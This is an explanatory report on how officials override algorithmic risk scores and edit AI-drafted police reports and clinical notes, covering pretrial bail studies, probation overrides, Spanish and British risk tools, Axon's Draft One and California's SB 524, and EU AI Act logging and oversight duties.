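effect of discretion = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate

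Both rates count only released people. A strict judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does scores zero, no matter how many recommendations she overrides. A positive number means the judge chose whom to release less well than the algorithm would have.

Judges jailed some of the low-scoring people the algorithm would have released, so the researchers couldn't observe the algorithm's misconduct rate directly. They estimated it using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. For all defendants below a given score, they plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct rate among those released. They then fitted a straight line to the 62 points and read off the misconduct rate at 100% release. Many judges released nearly all the low scorers, so the line didn't have to extend far beyond the data. For the 84.5% of defendants whom the tool recommended releasing, the estimated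 misconduct rate was 13.8%. A judge who releases the same share of defendants therefore does better than the tool if fewer than 13.8% of those released misbehave.

By this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Discretion raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points on average, or about 300 offences a year. The version Angelova and colleagues published in 2025 has the same main result.

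Without the random assignment, the researchers could have learned almost nothing from the records about how many judges did worse than the algorithm. When they assumed the best or worst about everyone in jail, the share could be anywhere from 0% to 98%.

The researchers also estimate that 69% of the judges did worse than they would have by choosing at random whom to release. This estimate is less certain, since the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. It depends on how the jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Of every 1,000 defendants, judges released 830, and about 132 of those misbehaved. The researchers estimate that 147 would have misbehaved if all 1,000 had been released. The 170 who were jailed would therefore have added only 15, a rate of 9%, compared with 16% among those released. But the figure of 147 has a margin of error of about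 20 either way, so the rate for the jailed group could be anywhere from zero to about 21%.

Other aims, such as preventing violence above all or being more lenient with young people, wouldn't explain why judges did worse than the algorithm. The law in this city lets them consider only the risk of missed hearings and new crime. The results were also similar when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new arrests or only violent arrests. When they grouped defendants by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges did worse than the algorithm in every group.

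In the Dane County trial, by contrast, the tool alone would probably have made more errors than the judges. Both results can be right, because the Dane County tool did badly largely by recommending cash bail too often, and a comparison at equal release rates removes that problem.

### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the others. They also didn't differ significantly in experience, gender, race, political party or legal training. Police work was the only background that mattered, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

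Angelova and colleagues put judges in the weaker group if they were at least 90% likely to be doing worse than the algorithm, and all others in the stronger group. The stronger group therefore probably includes some judges who do slightly worse than the algorithm, but its average misconduct rate was 1.5 points below the algorithm's. The weaker group's average was 3.5 points above the algorithm's.

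Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for noise. But the estimates for individual judges were imprecise, so the court can learn that some of its judges improve on the tool without being able to tell reliably which ones.

The two groups of judges treated the facts behind the score almost identically but differed in how they used other information. The researchers could study this because the city had kept the reports that judges read. Judges usually decided from the report before the hearing, which lasted under five minutes. The weaker judges were more likely to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact was a strong sign of risk. They were also more likely to release people whose reports listed aggravating factors, even though those factors predicted misconduct.

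In a survey of 28 of the judges, the weaker ones gave more weight to race when setting cash bail, while the stronger ones gave more weight to mental health, addiction and whether the defendant could pay.

The weaker judges also reacted more to shocking cases. In the four shifts after a judge heard the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while out on bail, the weaker judges' release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.6 points, while the stronger judges' rate hardly changed. Across all judges, the rate fell by 10 points for non-white defendants and by less than 1 point for white defendants. The misconduct rate among released people stayed about the same, so the extra detentions apparently didn't target the riskier defendants.

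At the same risk score, the stronger judges ordered supervision about 13 points more often and drug or alcohol conditions about 9 points more often, and set cash bail about 10 points less often. Treatment and supervision may prevent misconduct. If they do, some of these judges' apparent skill at predicting misconduct is skill at preventing it, and other judges couldn't match their results just by releasing the same people.

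### What happened when Kentucky and Virginia adopted scores

In 2011, Kentucky's legislature required judges to consider a bail score that the state already had. The law also made release without cash bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants. Judges could depart from the default if they gave a reason, according to Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*.

Judges often departed from the default. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac report in a brief for the American Constitution Society (2018) that the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points if judges had always followed the default. It rose by 4 points, from 63% to 67%. The median judge rejected the default in about two-thirds of cases. The Intercept (2020) reports that more than half of the initial improvement had disappeared by early 2016, and that nobody oversaw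 how judges used the scores. Judges who have to give a reason can easily supply one if they know that nobody will check it.

These figures show that the law largely failed to get more people released, even without data on who later missed court, but they don't show which overrides were mistakes.

Stored scores also helped Albright find that judges were more likely to override a "moderate" score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson told The Intercept that judges read "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a warning for Black ones. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges' resistance to a risk tool, concludes from this research that Kentucky's reform increased racial disparities in pretrial release. A log of only final decisions would show a racial gap, but not that part of it arose because judges overrode the same recommendation more often for Black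 defendants.

Kentucky's judges often overrode the default, but it still influenced them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright compared cases with and without a recommendation to the judge. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. Albright argues that this happened because a judge who follows official advice takes less of the blame if the defendant commits a crime. If so, an explicit recommendation affects judges differently from a score alone, and a usable record has to show which one the judge saw.

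Judges' behavior around elections is more evidence that blame matters. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election followed detention recommendations much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed. An override rate measured only in the months before an election would therefore be a misleading guide to how these judges usually decide.

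Virginia gave its judges risk scores for use in sentencing rather than bail decisions. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to the scores but also systematically departed from the recommendations. They detected no improvement in public safety and no fall in imprisonment. *Ghosting the Machine* adds that Virginia's judges gave Black defendants harsher sentences than others with the same score.

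A Virginia override is harder to call wrong than a bail override in Angelova's city, because a sentence has legitimate purposes besides preventing reoffending. Stevenson and Doleac think the Virginia judges may have been pursuing some of these. A judge may, for example, show mercy to a 19-year-old because of his youth, even though his youth raises his risk score. The judge can agree that he is likely to reoffend and still think a long sentence would be unjust.

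### Probation officers who raise the risk level

US federal probation officers use the Post Conviction Risk Assessment (PCRA) to decide how closely to supervise people after a conviction. Officers score each person on 15 factors, for a total between 0 and 18, and the total determines one of four risk levels. An officer can override the level with a supervisor's approval. National policy provides for overrides in certain cases, such as people convicted of sex offences. For any other override, the officer must write a full justification.

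The system keeps the original risk level beside the new one, so Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020) could test both in *Risk Assessment Overrides*. Two of the four researchers worked for the federal courts' administrative office. Of 259,571 people, 10.6% had an override, and nearly all overrides raised the level. The table covers only the people with an override and shows how many were rearrested within two years.

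| Risk level | Rearrested, grouped by original level | Rearrested, grouped by level after the override | People at this level originally | People at this level after the override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.0% | 9.7% | 12,766 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 18.7% | 7.5% | 9,452 | 5,503 |
| Moderate | 27.9% | 16.9% | 5,229 | 4,801 |
| High | 18.2% | 16.9% | 33 | 17,001 |

The original levels separated these people well. Those at moderate risk were four times as likely to be rearrested as those at low risk. After the overrides, the moderate and high levels had the same rearrest rate. The score on the ranking measure that banks use to test their grades fell from 67% to 56%, where 50% is no better than chance.

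Much of that fall comes from a blanket practice rather than officers' judgement of individuals. Officers moved 93% of the people with sex-offence overrides to the highest level, so the levels could no longer distinguish between most of them, and the measure fell from 66% to 51% for this group. Discretionary overrides, where officers judged the individual, lowered it much less, from 67% to 63%. Federal policy has since changed to require officers to complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level to someone with a sex-offence conviction.

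Closer supervision might also have prevented some arrests, which would make correct overrides look needless. Cohen and colleagues reject this explanation because the overall rearrest rate is 15.0% under both sets of levels, but both sets contain the same people, so the rates would match whatever effect supervision had. More helpfully, an earlier federal study that they summarise found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others who had started at the same level. The original level was therefore probably about right, unless the extra supervision happened to cancel out the extra risk.

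Studies elsewhere had mostly similar results. In a Canadian sample of 3,646 people, staff lowered 144 risk levels and raised 93, and the new levels still predicted reoffending less well than the old ones. In Ohio, where staff overrode 7% of young people's risk levels, accuracy also fell, but the drop could have been due to chance.

The officers' written reasons may explain why the discretionary overrides didn't help. In more than half, officers cited something the PCRA already counts, such as drug problems or criminal history, so they were counting the same fact twice. In others, they cited electronic monitoring, which makes more work for the officer but doesn't make the person more dangerous. The courts could ask officers to name a fact that the score leaves out.

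### The case for letting officials disagree

No score contains everything that matters. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives two good reasons to let judges override scores: the data may be wrong, and the case may be unusual. If a clerk has attached another man's convictions to a defendant's file, the score will be wrong and a judge who notices should ignore it. A judge should also ignore a low score if the defendant told his cellmate yesterday that he plans to flee. The stronger judges in Angelova's city show that some people can use such information well, and a ban on overrides would stop them too.

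The outcome measures are imperfect too. An arrest isn't proof of a crime, and many crimes never lead to an arrest. People in heavily policed neighbourhoods are more likely to be arrested for the same behaviour. A missed hearing may mean that someone fled or that their transport failed. The federal study counts any new arrest for a misdemeanour or felony, so an officer gets no credit for raising a man's risk level because she rightly feared he might commit rape, if he was otherwise unlikely to be arrested. These problems affect the scores as well as the officials, since designers usually build and test the scores with the same kind of data. A tool can therefore predict arrests better than a judge without predicting danger any better.

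Banning overrides might also just hide them, whereas an open override with a written reason leaves a record to check. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers who can't change the supervision level may adjust their answers until the score gives the level they want. This would be as hard to spot as a bank analyst's change to a company's profit figures. Officers might also ignore the official level and supervise people more closely than it requires.

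### Spanish police and Catalan prisons

In Spain, a police officer who takes a report of domestic violence fills in a questionnaire, and the VioGén system uses the answers to calculate the victim's level of danger, which determines her protection. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly, while at the highest, she gets an alarm button and police track the aggressor.

AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* cites a 2014 study which found that officers kept VioGén's result in 95% of cases, a figure that may not describe current practice. It also reports that officers can raise the score if they see a greater danger. If they can't lower it, the 95% includes cases in which an officer thought the score was too high but had to accept it.

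Eticas, a Spanish organisation that examines algorithms, concluded in *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* that the decision "is being left to an algorithm". High agreement alone doesn't prove that, and Eticas couldn't check further because it had no access to the system. It had offered the interior ministry a free, confidential audit several times since 2018, but the ministry never accepted. Eticas then reconstructed what it could from outside, with help from a foundation that supports survivors. The government has not published comprehensive data on how well VioGén works, according to *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (The Star, 2024), a reprint of a New York Times investigation.

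Even full access wouldn't settle whether officers' overrides help, because protection changes the outcome. Suppose an officer raises a woman's risk level from low to high, she gets an alarm button, and her husband stays away. The record would look the same whether the officer saved her or she was never in danger. Researchers could learn something by comparing women whose scores fell just above and just below a cut-off, since they faced similar danger but received different protection. They would need the original scores, including those officers later raised.

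Catalonia's prisons use RisCanvi to estimate five risks, including violence in prison and reoffending after release. It affected about 7,713 people as of 2022, according to Euronews (2024). Staff start with a 10-factor screening and use a 43-factor version for anyone it flags and for some groups, such as people convicted of violence. The officials who decide on parole don't have to agree with its results, but they do in the great majority of cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. Eticas' *Automating (In)Justice* found that staff changed fewer than 5% of RisCanvi's results, and listed "missing human intervention" among the system's failings. Martínez Cristóbal, a legal scholar who studied both Spanish systems, blames automation bias.

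The government hired its own auditor, whose report is more favourable. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024) found that RisCanvi was about as accurate as comparable tools abroad and that its full version had no serious bias by sex, age or nationality. But the full version did not give a high-risk rating to between 44% and 81% of the people who later did what it was meant to predict, depending on the type of risk.

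These misses make the 5% change rate harder to interpret. Dribia roughly estimates that only about 5% of inmates go on to do any of these things. Among 1,000 inmates, that is 50 people, of whom the tool might miss between 22 and 41. Staff could in theory catch every one by changing fewer than 5% of the results, but the change rate doesn't show whether they changed the right ones.

Dribia also found weaknesses that would make overrides harder to study. The software had no documentation, and only one consultant at an outside supplier knew how to change it. If that person leaves, the prisons may be unable to recompute an old score, so a stored copy would be the only evidence of what staff saw. The prison data also didn't show who reoffended after release, so Dribia had to use a small research file on people who left prison in 2015. It advised the government to record outcomes systematically,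 publish the code, open anonymised data to researchers and produce an accuracy report at least every six months.

Catalonia's Justice Department has since defended RisCanvi against newer criticism and put its success at 75–80%, according to Ara's *Study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had no risk assessment*. That figure means little unless we also know how many inmates do what the tool predicts. If only 5% do, someone who rated every inmate low-risk would be right 95% of the time.

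### A British tool that would keep the recommendation

British police have long used a questionnaire called DASH to grade the danger in domestic abuse cases. The Centre for Economic Performance at the London School of Economics examined 16,203 cases with 1,917 repeat attacks. In 1,702 of those attacks, or 89%, DASH assessments had not identified the perpetrator as high-risk. This may overstate the failure rate, because a correct "high" grade can lead to protection that prevents the next attack, and the count leaves out prevented attacks.

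Hampshire and Thames Valley Police say DARAT, a machine-learning replacement, is still in development and not yet used for decisions. A supervising officer would see its recommendation and then set the final grade. The forces plan to store each recommendation in the police records system in a form that can't be altered, so an override wouldn't erase it. They also want to give feedback to officers who act on the recommendations. Officers now rarely find out what happened after they graded a case.

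Officers using DARAT will probably need more evidence to lower a grade than to raise one. This is reasonable if missing a dangerous man is much worse than protecting someone who didn't need it. But it will also make officers accept some high grades they doubt, so the forces should count upward and downward overrides separately. They will also have to record the protection each victim received. The developers list as one of the project's risks that nobody knows whether earlier police action changed the outcomes in their data.

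## Is the first draft kept when AI writes the report or the note?

A risk grade such as "high" is a single field that an officer either keeps or changes. A police report or clinical note is hundreds of words long, so almost every final version will differ somewhere from the AI's draft. An override rate near 100% would be useless to a department, because it would count a corrected comma the same as a removed false accusation.

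Yorke's reruns showed that generated text is hard to recreate, so anyone who wants to study the edits needs software that saves the draft.

A report or note is in one respect easier to evaluate than a bail decision. If the organisation keeps a recording of the incident or consultation, an auditor can check what people said, whatever the officer or doctor wrote afterwards. This largely avoids the selective labels problem, as long as the microphone picked up the facts in dispute.

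### How Draft One writes a police report

Draft One is the most popular AI tool for writing police reports in the United States. Its maker, Axon, is also the country's largest supplier of body cameras to police. Axon's *Draft One User Guide* (2026) describes the process:

1. The officer selects one or more recordings, and the software transcribes the sound.
2. The officer enters the type of incident, the seriousness of any charge and whether there was an arrest, then chooses a length, from about 200 words to 600–800.
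3. The software suggests details that may be missing, and the officer can speak or type extra notes.
4. The software generates a draft. The officer reads it and either inserts it into the report or discards it.
5. The officer edits the text, fills in bracketed prompts where the recording lacked information, signs a statement that the report is accurate, and files it.

The tool doesn't analyse the video, so a draft can't include a suspect's torn jacket unless somebody mentions it. By default, the tool also won't draft reports on felonies or arrests, though departments can allow both. Results from a department that keeps the default settings will therefore mostly cover minor incidents.

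The notes in step 3 are the closest thing Draft One has to a human-first record, because the officer gives them before seeing any draft. They aren't fully independent, since the AI's suggestions may steer them. Axon doesn't store the notes, and its log shows only that the officer provided some. Without the notes, the draft is also harder to check. If it mentions a knife that nobody mentions on the recording, the records don't show whether the officer typed it in or the AI invented it.

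The officer's memory may not be an independent check on the AI's account. David Ferguson, who heads Utah's association of criminal defence lawyers, worries that officers will absorb that account and later testify to it as their own, according to The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025).

### Drafts that disappeared by design

In July 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, reported that Axon's Draft One saved neither its first draft nor any later version before the final report. Officers who used another company's records system pasted the text into it, and the draft disappeared when they closed the window. EFF quoted an Axon product manager who said "we don't store the original draft and that's by design", partly to spare customers trouble over disclosure in court.

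In a statement printed in *Cops' favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used* (Belanger, 2025), Axon said it designed Draft One to mirror ordinary report writing, in which police have long saved only the final, approved report. The statement also cited an audit trail that users can't alter. An Axon employee had compared the tool to a word processor, reasoning that nobody expects an officer to save every draft while typing.

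That comparison is reasonable for changes officers make to their own writing, but here Axon's software writes the first draft. EFF argues that the version Axon sends and the version the officer edits should count as two records. For measuring review, EFF is right, because deleting Draft One's text removes the only good evidence of what the officer changed.

The audit trail recorded that an officer had requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the draft contained. Some departments couldn't find the reports that AI had helped to write. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida found more than 3,000 from December 2024 to March 2025, but only because it required each one to include a disclosure with the words "Draft One".

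### California's first-draft rule

California's Senate Bill 524 (SB 524) has applied to police reports since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 524*, a police agency that uses AI to write a report must:

- keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the official report
- keep an audit trail for equally long that identifies who used the AI and which video and audio, if any, went into the report
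- name the AI program in the report and disclose that AI wrote all or part of it
- have the officer sign to confirm that they reviewed the report and that its facts are correct

California's law defines the first draft as the initial text "produced solely by artificial intelligence". This draft is a pre-override record, so anyone with access to both it and the final report can see what changed. *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (Felix, Kanewske and Elliott, 2026) compares the law with AI laws in Texas, Colorado and Utah, and lists a draft retention rule only for California. According to EFF, a separate Utah law on police reports requires a disclaimer and a certificate of accuracy, but California's law goes further. A bill summarised by BillTrack50 has a retention rule like California's that would also apply when AI significantly edits a report.

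An earlier, stricter version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 524* (2025), as amended that March, would have required agencies to keep every draft and change and to identify who made each change. These names would have been useful because supervisors also read the reports. Suppose a supervisor spots a wrong address and sends the report back, and the officer corrects it and signs again. Anyone comparing the first draft with the official report would credit the officer with catching an error that the supervisor caught.

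Two versions are still enough to measure the combined effect of everyone's review. But the required audit trail leaves out the model version, the settings and the time the officer spent, so a department that keeps only the legal minimum will struggle to explain why officers' edits changed from one year to the next.

The law may also not require agencies to keep the worst drafts. If an officer reads a draft, discards it and writes the report alone, AI arguably didn't create the report, so the agency needn't keep the draft. A study of the remaining drafts would then make the AI look better than it is. It would also omit officers' decisions to discard bad drafts, which are some of the most valuable decisions they make.

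### What Draft One keeps now

When the governor signed SB 524, EFF pointed out that departments would need Axon to change the product, save the drafts themselves or stop using it. Axon changed the product, and the May 2026 guide describes a setting, available only to American law enforcement, that saves the AI's text from before the officer inserted it into the report. The setting doesn't save intermediate edited versions.

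The setting is off by default because, Axon says, departments should update their policies before they start storing drafts. This default is convenient for departments, but many outside California may never turn the setting on.

It isn't clear from the guide which version Axon saves if an officer asks for a longer draft, or adds a note and tries again. Suppose the first draft names the wrong driver, the officer adds a note about it, and the second draft gets the name right. An analyst would see the correction by comparing the final report with the first draft, but not with the second. A full record would keep both, because the first shows the AI's mistake and the second shows the text the officer edited.

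A department can also turn retention on and still lose drafts too early. A second setting deletes a draft once the department has deleted all the recordings behind it, but California requires departments to keep the draft as long as the report. A department that kept footage for two years and reports for ten would lose each draft eight years too soon. Axon warns departments that keep reports longer than footage to leave this setting off. Even if they do, nobody can tell whether an edit was right once the footage is gone.

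The logs record what the officer entered about the incident, so a supervisor can see when the software blocked a draft about an arrest and the officer then changed what they had entered to get one.

### Can planted errors show that officers read the draft?

Departments can have Draft One insert absurd sentences into its drafts, such as one about a spy network of "highly trained squirrels". The officer can't file the report or copy the full text until those sentences are removed.

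Draft One's planted errors resemble the fake weapons that airport security software inserts into X-ray images, but the airport system records whether the screener missed one. Draft One blocks any report that still contains a planted error, so no filed report contains one. The filed reports therefore don't show whether an officer read each line carefully or pressed "submit", got an error message and only then looked for the planted errors. A count of failed first attempts would distinguish these cases, but the audit events that Axon lists don't include failed attempts.

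Even that count would mostly measure whether officers skim, because a squirrel in a draft is easy to spot. An error that changes "I didn't hit him" to "I hit him" is harder to notice because the sentence still makes sense.

The police chief in Heber City, Utah, told his city council about another department's AI-written report in which an officer turned into a frog. He blamed a Harry Potter film playing in the background. But the sentence closely resembles the errors Axon plants, and if that department used Draft One, it may have been planted. A saved draft could settle whether it was, because Axon saves the text before the software adds any planted errors.

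The Park Record's reporting suggests that the planted-error setting affects how much time officers save. The Summit County Sheriff's Office in Utah tried Draft One with six deputies for 90 days. It considered the planted errors essential, found the time savings less impressive with them on, and dropped the product. Heber City had the setting off, and its chief didn't know it existed. One of his sergeants said a report that would have taken an hour took eight minutes.

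These are anecdotes from two small trials, but they fit the suspicion that some of the time saved comes from checking less. The only randomised trial of the time-saving claim found no measurable difference in how long officers spent on reports, according to *SB 524* (2025), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

Researchers who compare departments therefore need to know which safeguards each one uses. Marketplace's *Police depts. are quietly disabling AI report safeguards* (2025) discusses a Mother Jones investigation into departments that turn them off. The original version of the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police to publish whether they use planted errors and minimum-edit rules. The legislature's summary of a later version mentions neither. According to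 FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026), the bill passed the state Senate 28–0 but apparently never passed the House.

### Does a minimum number of changes help?

Draft One's other optional check requires officers to change at least 10%, 20%, 30% or 40% of the words in a draft. A department can block reports that fall short or just warn the officer. Moving or deleting words counts as a change, as does typing an answer to a bracketed prompt, but removing planted errors doesn't.

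An officer with a 400-word draft has to change 40 words to reach 10%. Moving one 40-word paragraph is enough, and so is answering the prompts. A sample draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has five prompts in its closing passage alone, and an eight-word reply to each would meet the target without changing any sentence the AI wrote.

The rule also penalises officers whose drafts are good. If a 400-word draft is accurate and complete, the officer still has to change 40 words unnecessarily, and any of those changes could introduce a mistake. At 40%, the officer has to change 160 words, so using the draft might have no advantage over writing the report from scratch.

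The minimum-edit rule can also spoil the data. Without it, a department could at least find officers who never change anything and check some of their reports against the footage. Once the software blocks unedited reports, the least careful officers will learn to change just over 10% of the draft, and their records will look like everyone else's. A department that wants to study its officers' edits would do better to require no edits and save every draft.

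### What Axon learns from the edits

Axon runs its own comparison of drafts with final reports, in a programme that police agencies can leave. According to Axon's *FAQ*, a language model compares the two versions and writes a summary of the changes, corrections, deletions and additions. Axon stores the summaries, under a seven-year retention policy, to find out how to improve the drafts. It is particularly interested in what officers add, which it sorts into three groups:

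- physical evidence and lists of items, such as stolen property
- statements and identifications by witnesses and suspects
- legal and procedural details, such as charges and court dates

Axon could learn a lot from this about what its drafts leave out. It is less useful for judging officers, because the model compares two texts without checking either against the recording. If an officer changes "he pushed her" to "he punched her", the summary can show the change but not whether it made the report more accurate.

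Removing personal details could also hide one of the most important corrections an officer can make. If a draft says that Smith hit Jones and the officer changes it to Jones hit Smith, both versions read "[NAME] hit [NAME]" once the names are removed. The FAQ is inconsistent about whether the software removes names before or after it compares the texts. If it removes them afterwards, the summary could still mention that the two people's roles were reversed.

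A second Axon project uses the same pairs of texts to learn each department's preferred style. Axon's *Detailed Description of Use Case* says the project keeps only editing patterns that appear in more than 60% of a department's pairs, and deletes its temporary copies of the drafts and reports within six hours. The filter protects privacy and suits the purpose, since a department's style should show up in most of its reports. But it discards almost everything needed to evaluate human review. Even if officers corrected a false statement in one report out of ten, the pattern would fall well below the 60% threshold.

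### Clinical notes and replies to patients

AI scribes similarly listen to a medical consultation and draft a note, which the doctor edits and signs. Their errors can be serious. The Assembly committee's analysis describes testimony about a patient with HIV whose AI-written note called them an "intravenous drug user" after they mentioned pine needles in the yard.

If the doctor deletes those three words, the signed note shows no sign of the error, and the hospital can't count the error or the correction. If the doctor misses them, the next doctor may believe them. SB 524 covers only law enforcement, so it doesn't require a hospital to keep the draft that would show which happened.

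A hospital that wants to measure its doctors' review of AI-drafted notes needs the draft, the signed note and the recording, at least until somebody has compared a sample of them. AI-drafted replies to patients are easier to study in one way, because the patient's written message takes the place of the recording. A hospital that already stores the message and the reply it sent only needs to add the draft. It should also keep drafts that staff ignored, for the same reason that police should keep drafts that officers discard. Replies are harder to check than notes, though, because a reply can match the message perfectly and still give bad medical advice.

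**Sorting the edits.** Four classes are enough for a first comparison. A factual correction changes or removes something false. An omission edit restores something that the recording contains and the draft left out. An addition supplies something the AI had no way of knowing, such as what the doctor saw but didn't say aloud. A style edit changes only the wording. Suppose a doctor makes these edits to a 200-word draft note:

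| Edit | Class | Words changed |
|---|---|---|
| "Takes warfarin" becomes "stopped warfarin" | Factual correction | 1 |
| Adds "Penicillin causes a rash", which the patient said | Omission | 4 |
| Adds "Left calf swollen and tender on examination" | Addition | 7 |
| Rewords a paragraph of standard advice | Style | 40 |

The doctor changed 52 words, or 26% of the draft's length, and 40 of those changes made no difference to the patient's care. The most important edit may be the single word about warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause dangerous bleeding.

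Suppose two colleagues receive the same draft. One makes only the first two edits, so she fixes both of the AI's mistakes by changing 2.5% of the text. The other only rewords the advice, so he changes 20% of the text without fixing either mistake. A 10% minimum-change rule would block her note and let his through, and a manager who ranked doctors by the amount of text they changed would rank him far above her.

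The classes of edit also reflect two reasons for keeping a human involved. Corrections and omission edits repair the AI's work, so they should become rarer as the software improves, and could become almost unnecessary. Additions depend on someone having been in the room, so they could be needed just as much with a better AI scribe.

Someone still has to check the edits against the recording, because doctors can mistakenly change a true statement into a false one. The edits also omit errors that nobody caught, as does a log that records only overrides.

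Suppose an auditor listens to the recordings behind 100 randomly chosen notes and finds 50 false or missing statements in the drafts. The doctors fixed 20 of these errors but introduced 5 new ones, so review reduced the total by 30%, to 35. The sample has to include notes that nobody edited, since some of them may also contain errors, such as listing a drug that the patient stopped taking.

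## What do current AI laws and standards require to be logged?

California's police-report law requires agencies to keep the AI's first draft. The EU AI Act covers far more kinds of decisions but does not explicitly require this. It requires that some AI systems be able to record "events", that people be able to override those systems, and that providers monitor them after sale. The articles that impose these duties never mention the AI output, the final decision and the outcome together, so lawyers can disagree about whether the duties together require a record of the AI's output before human override.

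The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, gives the amended text. The amendment moved the dates but did not change the articles on logging and human oversight.

### Which systems, and from when

The logging and oversight duties apply only to high-risk systems. Some systems are high-risk because the Act lists their uses, which include scoring people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications, deciding who gets public benefits, and assessing whether someone may reoffend or become a victim of crime. The duties start on 2 December 2027 for these systems. Other systems are high-risk because they are part of products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices. The duties start on 2 August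 2028 for those.

A lender's consumer credit score therefore comes under the Act about eight months before most imaging AI does. A bank's grades for companies aren't on the list, because it covers creditworthiness only for natural persons. The list also doesn't obviously include software that drafts police reports.

If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the duties apply only if its design later changes significantly. A lender could install a scoring model in November 2027 and, without a significant redesign, run it for years with no logging duty under the Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 August 2030 as the final deadline for systems intended for public authorities. That deadline would cover VioGén and RisCanvi, the Spanish and Catalan risk tools, if they count as AI systems. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to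 generate outputs, so a points score whose designers set every weight by hand may not qualify.

### Article 12: recording "events"

Article 12 requires that high-risk systems "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs have to be able to capture events relevant to three purposes:

- identifying situations in which the system may present a risk, or may have changed substantially
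- helping the provider monitor the system after sale
- helping the deployer monitor the system in use

For most systems, the article specifies nothing further. It doesn't mention the output, the reviewer or the final decision, and it lets the provider decide much of what counts as "relevant". One provider of credit-scoring software could log every score as relevant to monitoring, while another could log only crashes, updates and unusual inputs. The second provider's log might record application 48213 only as "request received 10:02, no error", without the word "refer" or the 9% estimate.

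Article 12 also describes only automatic records, so it often won't cover the final decision. For example, an underwriter who types an approval into the lender's loan software creates a record, but the AI system didn't generate it.

For most systems, Article 12 does not require logs to include the output or the operator's identity. *ComplianceAtlas* (2026), which uses AI agents to look for gaps in a company's compliance, nevertheless treats both as mandatory fields. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026) is closer to the text. It treats the Act's logging duty as generic and proposes its own list of what a log must contain for anyone to reconstruct a decision.

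### The longer list for face recognition

The Act does list minimum fields for one kind of system, remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for example by comparing faces in camera footage with a watchlist. Its logs must be able to record:

- when each use started and ended
- the reference database
- the input data that led to a match
- who verified the result

Article 14 adds that nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. (National or EU law can waive this for police, border and asylum authorities if it considers the rule disproportionate.)

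This comes closer to a pre-override record than anything else in the Act, because a stored match is an AI output and the log identifies the reviewers. But it doesn't include the reviewers' decisions. If a system produces 200 matches in a month and the reviewers reject 50, a log with the minimum fields would show the 200 matched images and who checked each one, but not which 50 they rejected, so nobody could calculate the override rate from it. If the log also included each person's verdict, an analyst could see how often the two reviewers disagreed, which would help show whether the second check was genuine.

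The list also covers only inputs that led to a match. Like a hospital's drug-alert log, it leaves out the cases the system missed.

### Article 14: the power to override

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These overseers need to know the system's limits, guard against automation bias and read its output correctly. They must be able to reject or reverse that output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

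Neither article requires anyone to record an override. Article 14 requires only that overriding be possible, which a provider can demonstrate with a working override button and a manual. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) also treats the duty to keep a log and the duty of oversight as separate.

Article 14 may not require a person to review each case. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) distinguishes a person who must approve every decision from an overseer, who watches the system and can intervene. The paper argues that Article 14 calls for an overseer, and that a well-prepared one may protect people better than a clerk who signs every file. If that is right, a benefits office could comply by having a trained official watch a dashboard and intervene when something looks wrong. Most cases would then have no separate human decision to log alongside the AI output.

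### Articles 19 and 26: who keeps the logs

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs their systems generate, and Article 26 requires the same of deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the party's control. Each party must keep them for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law provides otherwise.

This can split the record between two companies. If a lender uses a scoring service that runs on the provider's servers, the provider may hold the scores while the lender holds the decisions and, later, the repayments. Both could comply with the Act even if no one could match the two sets of data, because the Act doesn't require a shared case identifier.

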